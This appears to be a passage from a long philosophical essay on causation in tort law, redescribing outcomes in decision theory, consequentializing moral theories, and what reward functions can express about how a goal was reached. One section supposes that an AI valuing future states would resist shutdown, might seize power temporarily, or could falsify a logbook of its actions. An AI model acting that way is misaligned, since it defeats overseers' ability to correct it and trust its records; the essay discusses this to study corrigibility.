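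If the bomber also wanted the guard dead, the two rules conflict directly, because the maxim makes him liable for the death and the rule on freakish routes does not. Lawyers could give up one of the rules, but a more attractive possibility is that courts normally excuse a defendant when the harm depended on a coincidence, unless he used the coincidence as a means. For example, someone who carelessly delays a train is not liable if a flood later hits it, but someone who delays it so that the flood will hit it is liable, however unlikely that would otherwise have been.

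On this reading, the maxim makes a defendant liable when the result he wanted comes about in the way he planned, however long or improbable the route, but not necessarily when it comes about in some other way. The gunman whose shot stampeded the wild pigs would then escape liability for the death. That goes further than ordinary opinion, since Pizarro and his colleagues found only that people blame the person less in such cases.

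It is hard to say how closely the route must match the plan. Suppose a man swings a stick at a woman's left eye, but she turns and loses an ear instead. It would be absurd to excuse him because he missed the eye. It would be odder still to require someone who meant harm to foresee the route more exactly than the careless workmen in Edinburgh had to. We could require only a match in kind, as the House of Lords did, but we would again have to decide what counts as the same kind.

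Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, thinks courts should not allow a defendant's intentions to extend causal connections at all. A court has already counted the intention in deciding that the defendant did wrong, and Moore thinks it is a mistake to count it again in deciding what the defendant caused.

### From wrongness to cause to liability

Moore is defending a view that Knobe and Shapiro call formalism. Formalists think that proximate cause is a fact about the world, which a judge should establish before asking who is responsible. Legal realists think that the judge first decides who ought to pay and then calls that person's act the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro propose that judges, like everyone else, make two moral judgments with a causal judgment in between:

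1. The act was wrong, or at least broke a norm.
2. It was therefore the cause of the harm, rather than one of the many background conditions.
3. The person who did it should therefore be liable.

Since the first judgment is about the act and the third is about liability, the reasoning is not circular.

Knobe and Shapiro illustrate the idea with a case from New York. In 1924 a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old. The boy's mother tried to return it, and when the shopkeeper refused, she hid it. Six months later the boy found it and shot at a paper target in the cellar with a friend. A shot passed through the target and a hole in the cellar door, and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable because the force he had set in motion had not yet "come to rest". That phrase probably didn't decide the case. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, the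 judges saw the sale as a cause of the injury partly because it was wrong.

In one experiment behind the model, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk for the administrative assistants. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take hers anyway. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Both acts are typical, and if either person had not taken a pen, she would have had one. Yet participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and that the assistant had not.

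Realists might reply that people simply want to blame the professor. Knobe and Shapiro think that norms in general, not just blame, explain the result. We say that a sunny day, rather than the oxygen in the air, put us in a good mood, because sunny days are less common, and blame plays no part in that judgment. They also point out that many American states do not allow family members to sue each other for negligence. If a drunk driver runs over his wife in such a state, he doesn't have to pay her damages, but no judge would deny that he caused her injuries. This is a strong argument against the cruder kind of realism, on which "proximate cause" just means "the person who should pay".

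Another of Knobe and Shapiro's arguments, based on an 1898 Wisconsin case, is weaker. A careless fire and a natural one together burned down a building, and the court excused the person responsible for the careless fire. Realists would expect the wrongdoer to be held liable, but Knobe and Shapiro's model predicts the court's decision because it allows a normal event to displace a wrongful one as the cause when either would have been enough. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts almost always impose liability in such cases, so a theory that predicts the Wisconsin result has to explain why it is unusual.

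Sebok objects that the model fits cases in which either of two acts might be the cause, but not the case of the dropped pistol. The adult acted abnormally by handing a child a loaded gun, while the child did nothing abnormal in dropping something heavy. The model therefore seems to make the adult the cause of the broken toe, but nearly every tort lawyer would say that he is not liable for it. The risk rule gives the right answer by comparing the adult's wrong with the injury, not with what the child did.

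Some psychologists doubt that the participants in such experiments are judging causes. Samland and Waldmann point out that the question of who caused something is ambiguous. It can be a request for a causal explanation or mean "Who is accountable for this?" People who named the professor may have been answering the second question, in which case the experiment is better evidence of how people interpret the question than of how they understand causation.

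*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) poses a different challenge. In its story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the special effects, releases colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are hurt. In one version the festival has no rule about smoking, and in another it has banned smoking. In the other two, Mark breaks a rule unrelated to the fire, either by coming in his underwear when the festival doesn't allow people to go topless or by refusing to wear a green cap for a world record attempt.

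Each of the 195 participants read one version and rated how much Mark had caused the injuries. Compared with the version without a rule, the ban on smoking raised the rating by 1.01 standard deviations, the dress code by 0.63, and the green cap by 0.45, even though wearing a cap would not have kept the powder from catching fire.

In a second experiment, 287 people saw the version without a rule alongside one of the others. The smoking ban still raised the rating, by 0.70 standard deviations, but the dress code and the cap no longer made a significant difference. Most participants now gave Mark the same rating whatever he was wearing. Güver and Kneer conclude that a wish to blame Mark biased the earlier ratings, and that people correct themselves when they can see what they are doing. Some participants may just have wanted to look consistent, but we would expect that to have removed more of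 the smoking ban's effect too.

This is awkward for Knobe and Shapiro, though perhaps more for their advice to courts than for their psychology. If breaking any norm makes a person seem more causal, not wearing a cap could have that effect too. But the first step in their model is supposed to be a judgment about the act that contributed to the harm, and Mark contributed by smoking, which broke no rule in that version. A judge who relied on her ordinary sense of causation might hold him liable because he wasn't wearing a cap.

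The risk is real because courts often invite people to rely on their ordinary sense of causation. The US Supreme Court has appealed to "the common understanding" of causation, and judges often decline to explain the term to juries. In two earlier experiments with 593 participants, Güver and Kneer found that irrelevant and silly rules affect causal judgments, and they warned against assuming that the legal concept of causation matches the ordinary one. A judge could reduce the risk by asking jurors to imagine the same accident without the irrelevant offense.

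Most of this research concerns two independent acts that happen at about the same time, as with the pens. Lawsuits more often involve chains, in which one person's act leads to another's, as the sale of the air rifle led to the shot. *Who Caused It?* (2025) compared the two kinds of abnormality in chains and found that people tended to pick an act as the cause if it broke a rule, but not if it was merely unusual. Knobe and Shapiro had argued that both effects come from a single sense of what is normal, so the result suggests that their explanation is too simple for the cases that matter most in court. It does not undermine the more basic claim that people's view of what is wrong affects their view of what caused the harm.

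### To deter harm or to repair it

Whether courts should follow ordinary judgments of causation depends partly on what tort law is for. Many legal economists think its purpose is to give people an incentive to take efficient precautions. If so, it may be enough for liability that an act made the harm more likely. The camper whose fire arrived an hour late was just as careless as the other camper, and making him pay too would give future campers another reason to put out their fires. Some legal economists, following Ronald Coase, go further and would place the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, whether or not that person caused it.

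On the rival view, tort law serves corrective justice, which holds that someone who has wrongfully harmed another person owes it to her to repair the harm. On this view, the late camper owes the owner nothing because he didn't destroy her house, and a court that made him pay would be fining him rather than making him repair anything. Corrective justice also explains the thin-skull rule well, because the attacker must repair the harm he did, even if he expected to do less.

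Deterrence can explain some of the rules too. Threatening people with liability for accidents they can't foresee is pointless, which supports the results in both 1963 cases. Deterrence can also explain the thin skull rule, since attackers who paid only for average injuries would pay too little overall. A few rules never had much to do with repair. To protect a young industry from ruin, nineteenth-century New York courts held that a railroad whose sparks burned down a town was liable only for the first house to catch fire. But deterrence has trouble explaining preemption, where courts let an equally careless person escape liability because someone else's fire came first.

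Training an artificial agent by reward is closer to deterrence, since a low score changes what the agent does and compensates nobody. A designer might therefore have good reason to give both campers the same low score, although a court would treat them differently. The owner of the house could approve of both decisions, because she can want the second camper to be more careful without thinking he owes her compensation for the house.

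Lord Justice Harman mentioned a third possibility when he ruled against Doughty. The law could make employers insure their workers against every accident at work, as an earlier British scheme had roughly done. Doughty would then have been compensated whether the liquid had splashed or erupted, and the court would not have had to consider what the factory could have foreseen. Such a scheme would meet an injured worker's need for compensation better than negligence law does, but it would not establish whether anyone had wronged him.

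## Whether a preference about the route can be rewritten as one about outcomes

The Model Penal Code handles merged fires by describing the burned house so exactly that the description takes in part of how it burned. We can do the same with any preference about a route:

1. Any fact about how a result came about can go into the description of the outcome.
2. Two routes to the same result then lead to two different outcomes.
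3. A preference between the routes is therefore a preference between outcomes.
4. Expected utility theory covers preferences between outcomes of any kind, so it covers this one.

According to expected utility theory, a rational person's preferences can be described by giving each outcome a number, its utility, and ranking options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose the refund customer gives 10 to a refund from an honest claim, 6 to a refund from a lie, and 0 to an honest claim that fails. Even if the lie is sure to work, she should want the assistant to be honest whenever an honest claim has more than a 60% chance of success. Her outcomes are what Sen called comprehensive outcomes, because they include how the refund was obtained, and her dislike of lying lowers the utility of a refund by four points.

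### The mother and the coin

A harder case is a preference about chance. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children she loves equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Peter Diamond had raised the same difficulty in 1967 against John Harsanyi's use of expected utility to measure a society's welfare.

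The mother seems perfectly sensible, yet she violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind expected utility theory. The axiom says that if you like one lottery at least as much as another, you must still do so after mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For the mother, this works out as follows:

1. She likes "the son gets the treat" at least as much as "the daughter gets the treat".
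2. Mix each of these, half and half, with "the son gets the treat".
3. The first mixture is just the son getting the treat for certain. The second is a coin toss between the children.
4. By independence, she must like giving the treat to her son at least as much as tossing the coin. But she prefers to toss.

If the treat is worth u whichever child gets it, the toss is worth ½u + ½u, which is also u. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that independence forces preferences to be linear in probabilities, so a toss can never be worth more than the better of its two results.

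The violation disappears if we describe the outcomes in more detail. There are then four outcomes, since each child can get the treat outright or after a fair toss. Suppose the mother values either child getting it outright at 10 and either child getting it after a toss at 12. The toss is then worth 12, which is more than giving the treat outright to either child.

The finer description also explains why the mother doesn't toss again. Suppose the coin favors the daughter, and the son argues that since his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, she should toss again. If the outcomes are only "daughter" and "son", he is right, and the same argument applies every time he loses. Most mothers would tell him that he has had his chance. Machina thought that a risk someone has already borne is used up but can still matter. Under the finer description, the daughter would now be getting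 the treat after a fair toss, so a second toss would add nothing.

John Broome's account of fairness suggests why the toss should be worth two extra points. As *Treating Broome Fairly* describes it, fairness means treating equal claims equally and does not require satisfying them, so the mother would be perfectly fair if she threw the treat away. But she presumably also wants somebody to enjoy it. A toss gives the children equal chances of getting the treat, though not equal shares.

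### A theory that nothing can contradict

The problem with this method is that it can make any ranking of lotteries, however strange, fit expected utility theory. Let V(L) be a number that records how highly a person ranks lottery L. If we describe each outcome as "x, as a result of L" and give it the utility V(L), whatever x is, then every possible result of L has the same utility. The expected utility of L is therefore also V(L), so the person maximizes expected utility. This would be true even if she preferred a 40% chance of a treat to a 50% chance, and a 30% chance to both.

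Decision theorists noticed this long ago while arguing about a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, present it with an urn of 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of French francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
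| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Expected utility theory does not allow that combination, because in each choice balls 12–100 pay the same under both options. Both choices therefore depend only on whether 0.11 × u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).

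Defenders of the theory reply that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. Someone who turned down a certain 100 million and got nothing will regret her choice, while someone who would probably have got nothing anyway will not. Redescribing the first zero as "0 with regret" removes the inconsistency. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that this flexibility had a drawback, since two payoffs of zero no longer counted as the same outcome. Amos Tversky added in 1975 that without some limit on redescription the theory is empty, both as a description of behavior and as advice.

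Baccelli and Mongin make two further objections. First, redescriptions are often incomplete. A person prone to regret would also be annoyed if she took the safe 100 million and then saw ball 7 come up, but the usual redescription leaves that outcome unchanged. Second, redescription preserves the axiom only by leaving it nothing to apply to. They want a redescription under which the axiom implies the puzzling choices, but they find that the existing theories of regret and disappointment can either keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

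The example of the mother is open to the complaint about triviality. With four outcomes, independence applies to gambles such as a half chance that the daughter gets the treat outright and a half chance that the son does. No coin toss can produce that gamble, because a treat that depends on a toss is not given outright.

But her redescription can still rule out some choices. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of expected utility and limiting the utility function instead. For example, we might require that the toss always add two points, whatever the treat and whichever child wins it. If the daughter would enjoy the treat more than her brother by g points, giving it to her outright is worth 10 + g, and tossing is worth 12 + g/2. The mother should therefore toss when g is below 4 and give her daughter the treat when g is above 4. If she tosses when g is 6 but not when it is 2,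 her choices contradict this version of the theory.

### Who decides which differences count

Broome's own remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only when the difference between them gives someone a rational ground for preferring one. The son has a reasonable complaint if his mother passes him over without giving him a chance, so "outright" and "after a fair toss" count as different outcomes. Whether she tosses a quarter or a dime makes no difference to anyone, so those outcomes count as the same. If she would rather toss a quarter than give the treat to her daughter outright, but would rather give it outright than toss a dime, her preferences are inconsistent, and the rule does not let us remove the inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes.

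This gives the theory some content again, but somebody has to judge what it is rational to care about. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could mean two things. It could mean only that a person's choices fit the attitudes she happens to have, in which case a fondness for quarters is enough and the theory rules out almost nothing. Or it could mean that the attitudes themselves are justified, in which case the theorist has to decide, without help from the axioms, whether fairness, politeness or regret deserves concern.

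James Dreier also objects that an outsider can often think of an unusual concern that would make a person's choices consistent, but the person may not have that concern and may just have made a mistake. This suggests letting the person decide, so that two outcomes differ if and only if she prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin favor this rule over Broome's, though they admit that it can be hard to apply. We can ask the mother whether she cares about the toss, but it is less clear what we would learn by asking someone facing Allais's urn whether she sees two kinds of zero.

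Sometimes we hardly need to ask what a person actually prefers. In Sen's example, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She would have drunk tea either way, but she learns something about her host from the second invitation. Baccelli and Mongin allow Broome's rule in easy cases like this, as a charitable guess about the person's actual preference.

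I think the refund customer's own preferences are the right place to start, because the question is what she objects to, not whether she should object. But they can't be the whole answer. If she approves of a lie on Monday and rejects the same lie on Tuesday, under the rule she can say that the day matters to her. To tell whether that is a principle or a whim, we have to ask for her reasons.

### Recasting moral theories

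Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about right and wrong. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Their opponents point to acts that seem wrong even though they have the best results, such as breaking a promise for a small gain in total happiness. In 1993 Dreier described a simple answer, which is to count whatever makes the act wrong under the opposing theory as a bad feature of the outcome. The bad consequences of breaking a promise then include the fact that a promise was broken.

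Philosophers call this kind of rewriting consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that it works because it is now standard for an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself.

People rewrite preferences about the route as preferences about outcomes for different reasons. Douglas Portmore wants a better moral theory that keeps the appealing idea that we may always bring about the outcome we ought to prefer. Dreier wants to show that the contrast between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant, since two theories with the same verdicts are like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar rejects the rewritten theory as an account of why acts are wrong, but uses it to work out what his own theory implies when people don't know all the facts.

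The rewriting also works in reverse. A Kantian who thinks right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity can add that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximizes happiness. This "Kantian" theory has the same verdicts as utilitarianism. So being able to recast a theory as a ranking of outcomes is no evidence that its supporters were thinking about outcomes.

Can we recast every moral theory in this way? Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that we can't, at least if consequentialism means that there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes, the same for everyone, and that the right options are always those at the top. Brown showed that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

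- **Agent neutrality:** which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights allows dilemmas if a person can ever face a choice in which every option violates a right. A theory that requires us only to do well enough can violate dominance. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the cutoff falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right.

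Dominance has the same form as the Weak Axiom, with "right" in place of "chosen", and the polite guest's choice at the fruit tray violates both. But we can't rescue these theories by describing outcomes more finely, as we did for the guest, because each outcome in Brown's proof is already a complete possible world. We would instead have to change "better outcome" to mean "better relative to this person" or "better relative to these alternatives".

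Brown considers and rejects the idea that we all ought to maximize the same thing, namely what is good relative to ourselves, just as two runners in a race in a sense share the goal of winning. Such a theory never has to compare a world as it is for me with a world as it is for you, since nobody chooses between them. Many rankings that differ only in these comparisons would therefore give the same verdicts, so there is no single thing that we all ought to maximize. This is correct, but the objection seems minor, because Portmore could accept that each person has her own ranking and still say that she should choose the highest-ranked outcome available to her.

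The proof also assumes that any set of worlds could be a set of options for anybody. Brown admits that this is unrealistic, because you could never choose a world in which you don't exist. If we allow only realistic choices, it may turn out that no world is an option for two different people. Agent neutrality would then hold automatically, as independence did once the mother had four outcomes. (Defenders of the recasting project usually promise to recast only "plausible" theories, and *Going Algorithmic* notes that they can't afford to call too many theories implausible.)

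### Killing one to prevent five killings

Suppose a gang will kill five strangers unless Nora kills a sixth. Many people think she must not do it. Robert Nozick explained such judgments by treating rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations. Anyone who wants to recast this view as a ranking of outcomes has to rank the outcome in which Nora refuses above the one in which she kills.

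A score that simply counts killings as bad can still favor killing. Suppose Nora must kill one person to prevent five other killings. If each killing scores −1, she gets −1 if she kills and −5 if she refuses, so by this score she should kill. Making each killing a thousand times worse doesn't change the ranking, because the five killings become worse by the same factor. Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it missed the point of having rights.

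Nora could instead give extra weight to her own killings, say −10 each, compared with −1 for killings by others. Refusing now scores −5 and killing scores −10. The usual argument for this weighting is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. With twelve strangers at stake, however, the weighting would require her to kill, which someone who believes in an absolute constraint will not accept.

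The next step is to treat Nora's own killings as infinitely bad. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a ban on lying in roughly this way, with each person assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. But an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. If even accidental killings count, Nora can't drive to work, because there is a tiny chance that she will run somebody over.

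The continuity axiom also causes trouble for the claim that expected utility theory covers any preference about a route. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists continuity among the theory's axioms. Continuity requires, roughly, that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Consider a refund customer who would never accept a lie. She prefers an honest refund to an honest refusal, and an honest refusal to a refund obtained by a lie. If she also rejects every gamble with any chance of a lie, no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the refusal. Describing her outcomes more finely won't help, because they already mention the lie. She has a clear ranking of outcomes, but no ordinary utility function represents it.

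A different version of the case is a problem even for moderate weights. Suppose Nora has planted a bomb that will kill five people, regrets it, and can stop it only by killing a bystander. All the killings would now be hers, so killing the bystander scores −10, leaving the bomb scores −50, and the ranking favors killing. Many who believe in the constraint would still forbid it. The ranking can be changed again to give special weight only to what Nora does now, which makes it relative to the time as well as to the person.

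*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends another approach, in which constraints come from assessing states of affairs in the first person. "I kill someone" and "Nora kills someone" may describe the same event, but Nora sees it differently when she thinks of it as her own act. The paper uses this difference to argue, against Brown and others, that an agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints.

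Even if a ranking gives all the right verdicts, it may give the wrong reasons. Christopher Howard objects that, on such a ranking, Nora refuses because she prefers to keep her own hands clean, when the real reason is the value of the stranger she would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nora can have both reasons. Because the stranger's life has this value, she ought to prefer not to use him as a means, and because she ought to prefer that, killing him is wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence. But if the value of the stranger's life already explains why she must not kill him, a critic can still ask what the preference adds.

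### Future states and whole histories

Some AI safety researchers use a different distinction, between preferences about the state of the world at some future time, typically long after an agent has acted, and all other preferences. They are looking for a way to build a capable AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals. An AI that cares only about the distant future tends to have a reason to resist, since being switched off would usually stop it from bringing about the future it prefers.

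Suppose we want an AI to make paperclips while leaving people in control. If its goal is that people end up in control, it could still meet that goal by seizing power now and handing it back once the paperclips are made. A goal that people remain in control throughout rules this out. A ranking of final states of the world can't naturally express this second goal, because the goal also depends on what happens along the way.

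Critics reply that a preference about whole histories is still a preference about consequences. A century in which people stay in control is a result of the AI's actions, just as a warehouse full of paperclips would be. The critics are right if "outcome" means everything that happens, as it does for Brown.

But if we know only that an agent ranks whole histories, we can't predict how it will behave, because any behavior is the best way to satisfy some ranking of histories, just as any choice among lotteries maximizes some expected utility. Suppose a diner pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, another cent to swap it back, and so on all evening. He is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up eating, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Knowing that an agent ranks distant future states is much more informative, because many different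 goals of that kind give it reason to acquire power first. The distinction between the two kinds of ranking is therefore useful, even if "consequentialist" is the wrong name for one of them.

The distinction between preferences about the route and preferences about outcomes is blurry, because the present contains records of the past. If every event goes into a logbook, an AI that cares about how things happened could instead care about what the logbook will contain in ten years. But if the AI can alter the logbook, it could act however it likes and falsify the entries afterwards. If nobody can alter it, a preference about the logbook is nearly equivalent to a preference about the history. In principle, no logbook is needed, because the laws of physics are reversible and the exact position of every atom in ten years' time fixes what happened before, but nobody could write down a preference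 about honesty in terms of the positions of atoms.

Other critics think that even whole histories leave something out. Whether people can switch an AI off depends on what would happen if they tried, and a history in which they never try doesn't include that.

### What is left to disagree about

Some of these disputes end once we say which outcomes we mean. We can express an objection to lying by ranking complete histories, but not by ranking refund balances. We don't need to argue about whether a ranking of histories is "really" about outcomes. Whether we should choose acts by ranking histories at all is still a serious question, and not just one about wording.

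One reason for doubt is that what we ought to want can differ from what someone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sergio, who can save only one of two groups of drowning people, the smaller of which includes your child. You can properly hope that he saves the smaller group even if you think he ought to save the larger one. This doesn't refute Portmore, whose view concerns what Sergio himself ought to prefer, but the person who acts can be in a similar position.

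Suppose Nora wakes up in a hospital with no memory of the day before. A nurse tells her that either she killed one stranger to save five, or she refused and a gang killed the five. Nora may well hope that only one person died, even if she is sure that killing him would have been wrong. Someone who explains the constraint against killing with a ranking of outcomes can say that the ranking depends on the time, so that yesterday she should have preferred the history with five deaths and today she may prefer the one with a single death. Someone who thinks the stranger had a right not to be killed doesn't need the ranking to change, because the right limited only what Nora could do to him and not which history she could hope for.

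## What a reward function can express about how a goal was reached

The refund customer can express her dislike of lying by ranking complete histories. To train an assistant by reward, a designer has to turn that ranking into numbers and decide whether they depend on the final state, each step, the whole trajectory, or the policy that produced it.

A simplified refund case needs only four states. Each line below is a possible step, with a reward in parentheses:

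```
Request        -- honest claim (0) -->    Claim pending
Request        -- false claim (-4) -->    Claim pending
Request        -- break-in (-5) -->       Refunded
Claim pending  -- shop pays (+10) -->     Refunded
Claim pending  -- shop refuses (0) -->    Refused
```

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for getting a refund, subtracts 4 for lying and subtracts 15 for breaking in. Breaking in to take the refund then totals −5. The state "Claim pending" does not include whether the claim was true.

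### Scoring final states and steps

Suppose the score depends only on the final state, and let r be the function that assigns it.

1. Routes A, B and C all end in the state Refunded.
2. Each of them therefore scores r(Refunded), so their scores are equal whatever r is.

The designer can avoid this by describing the final state in more detail. If she splits Refunded into one state where the shop's computer system is intact and another where it is compromised, route C ends in a different state from route A and can score less. A score on final states can therefore penalize lasting damage, but not a lie that leaves no trace in the final state.

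A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. With the rewards above, route A earns 10, route B earns −4 + 10 = 6, and route C earns −5. This matches the customer's ranking, and the lie lowers the total by four points even if nobody discovers it.

But the customer may object only to profiting from a lie. If the shop refuses the false claim, she thinks no more about it. She would give 10 to an honest refund, 6 to a refund from a lie, and 0 to a refusal on either route. No Markov reward on these four states produces those totals. Let h and l be the rewards for the honest and the false claim, and p and q the rewards when the shop pays and when it refuses:

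- On the honest route, h + p = 10 and h + q = 0, so p − q = 10.
- On the dishonest route, l + p = 6 and l + q = 0, so p − q = 6.

These can't both be true. When the shop pays, the assistant is in "Claim pending" on either route, so the reward for the payment can't depend on whether there was a lie. Training often discounts later rewards at a fixed rate, but this shrinks p and q equally, so the contradiction remains.

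A designer who knew the shop well could still set the right average penalty. If the shop pays 75% of false claims, deducting 3 points for every lie penalizes the assistant as much on average as deducting 4 points for every lie that succeeds. But the 3-point penalty would be wrong for a shop that paid a larger or smaller share of false claims.

A fixed bonus for running fairly reproduces the rankings of the two runners, Ana and Ben. It does not reproduce Cora's, because she would rather lose than win after cheating. For her, p − q would have to be positive on one route and negative on the other.

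### Scoring trajectories and policies

A score on the whole trajectory can be any function of what happened, so it can express both Cora's ranking and the objection to profiting from a lie. It can't express a limit on how often something happens.

Suppose a successful claim scores 10 points, an honest claim succeeds 40% of the time, and a lie always works. The customer will tolerate lies in up to 10% of claims, and within that limit she wants as much money as possible. Honest claims average 4 points. Lying in 10% of claims raises the average to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so this is what she wants the assistant to do. But training maximizes the average score. If adding a few lies raises that average, a lie must score more than the average honest claim, so lying every time scores highest.

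Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and proved a closely related result. No score on trajectories can reward an agent for making something happen with at least a certain probability while giving no credit for going beyond it. (The mother who wants to toss a coin has a similar problem, unless the trajectory includes the toss.)

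A score on the policy can impose the 10% limit directly, because the policy determines how often the assistant lies. Subramani and colleagues show that such a score can also distinguish an assistant that would break in if the shop refused from one that never would, even at a shop that never refuses. No score on trajectories can distinguish them in that case. The customer has reason to care about the difference if she plans to use the assistant at other shops.

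Some objections can't be expressed even by a score on policies. Suppose she always prefers the policy that is less likely to lie, and considers the money only when two policies are equally likely to lie. Policies with the same chance of lying can still differ in how often they get the refund, so each chance of lying needs its own range of scores, and no two ranges can overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contains. But there are more possible chances between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists. Subramani and colleagues use rankings of this kind to show that some orderings of policies can't be represented by a numerical score. A very large penalty for lying would come close enough for most purposes.

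The more serious problems with scoring policies are practical. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive kinds of objective in general. A designer also usually can't tell by inspecting an assistant's policy whether it would break in. She would have to refuse its claims in a test and watch what it does, which means scoring trajectories again.

### Tasks that have no Markov reward

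Standard training methods use Markov rewards, so researchers have studied the limits of these rewards most closely. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer who conveys a task to a learning agent by choosing a reward. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. They prove that each of these categories includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

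Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. For example, suppose an assistant sends one claim on Monday and one on Tuesday, each to one of two clerks, Dora and Emil. The customer wants each clerk to get one claim and doesn't mind who gets which. The state includes only the day. Let M(D) be the reward for sending Monday's claim to Dora, T(E) the reward for sending Tuesday's claim to Emil, and so on.

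1. Dora then Emil must score more than Dora twice, so M(D) + T(E) > M(D) + T(D), and therefore T(E) > T(D).
2. Emil then Dora must score more than Emil twice, so M(E) + T(D) > M(E) + T(E), and therefore T(D) > T(E).

No reward satisfies both conditions. The better choice on Tuesday depends on what the assistant did on Monday, but Tuesday's reward doesn't.

Now suppose Emil is overworked, and the customer objects only if both claims go to him. Again, no Markov reward gives the other three plans equal scores and this one a lower score. But if the acceptable plans may differ in score, the designer can subtract one point for each claim that goes to Emil. The plans then score 0, −1, −1 and −2, with the unacceptable one last. The trained assistant will send both claims to Dora, which the customer accepts.

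Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their tasks at random, so we can't infer from these experiments how often a real designer would face this problem. A designer can check a given task with an efficient algorithm, also from Abel and colleagues, that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But the algorithm requires a complete description of the environment, and a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both.

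Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. Each state must have a list of best actions, and the set must contain every policy that always chooses from those lists. This rules out the task "always go in the same direction", which Abel and colleagues also discuss. If always going north and always going east are both optimal for a robot on a grid, then north and east are both on the list for every square, so zigzagging northeast is optimal too. A manager who tells her staff to treat all customers by the same rule, whichever rule they pick, sets a similar task.

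For the same reason, no Markov reward makes a random policy uniquely best. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then each move is optimal, so playing rock every time is optimal too. This would matter to a tax office that wants to choose whom to audit by lottery because it thinks a lottery is fair.

One reply is that the designer can choose a single acceptable policy. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a Markov reward can make it uniquely best by giving 0 for that action and −1 for any other. She could tell the robot to go north, or the assistant to use Dora on Mondays and Emil on Tuesdays. This works well when she knows what she wants in every state, but then the agent has little left to learn. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect ones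 correctly. If she rewards only steps to the north, a robot that goes straight east scores less than one that keeps turning but goes north half the time, even though only the robot going east does what she originally asked.

Skalse and Abate also prove that when a Markov reward can combine several goals, a weighted sum of them is enough to do it. A designer can charge four points per lie and pay ten per refund, but she can't impose the 10% limit this way, except in trivial cases. (They prove a further limit for instructions about what an agent could do, such as always remaining able to return to where it started.)

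### Adding a record of the past

The usual fix is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. If Tuesday's state includes who got Monday's claim, the designer can give a point for using the other clerk, which removes the contradiction.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, developed a systematic way to do this. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and rewards that depend on the current memory state. The customer who objects only to profiting from a lie needs two memory states:

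| Memory state | Event | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lie | False claim | 0 | Memory changes to "Lied" |
| No lie | Shop pays | 10 | Run ends |
| Lied | Shop pays | 6 | Run ends |
| Either | Shop refuses | 0 | Run ends |

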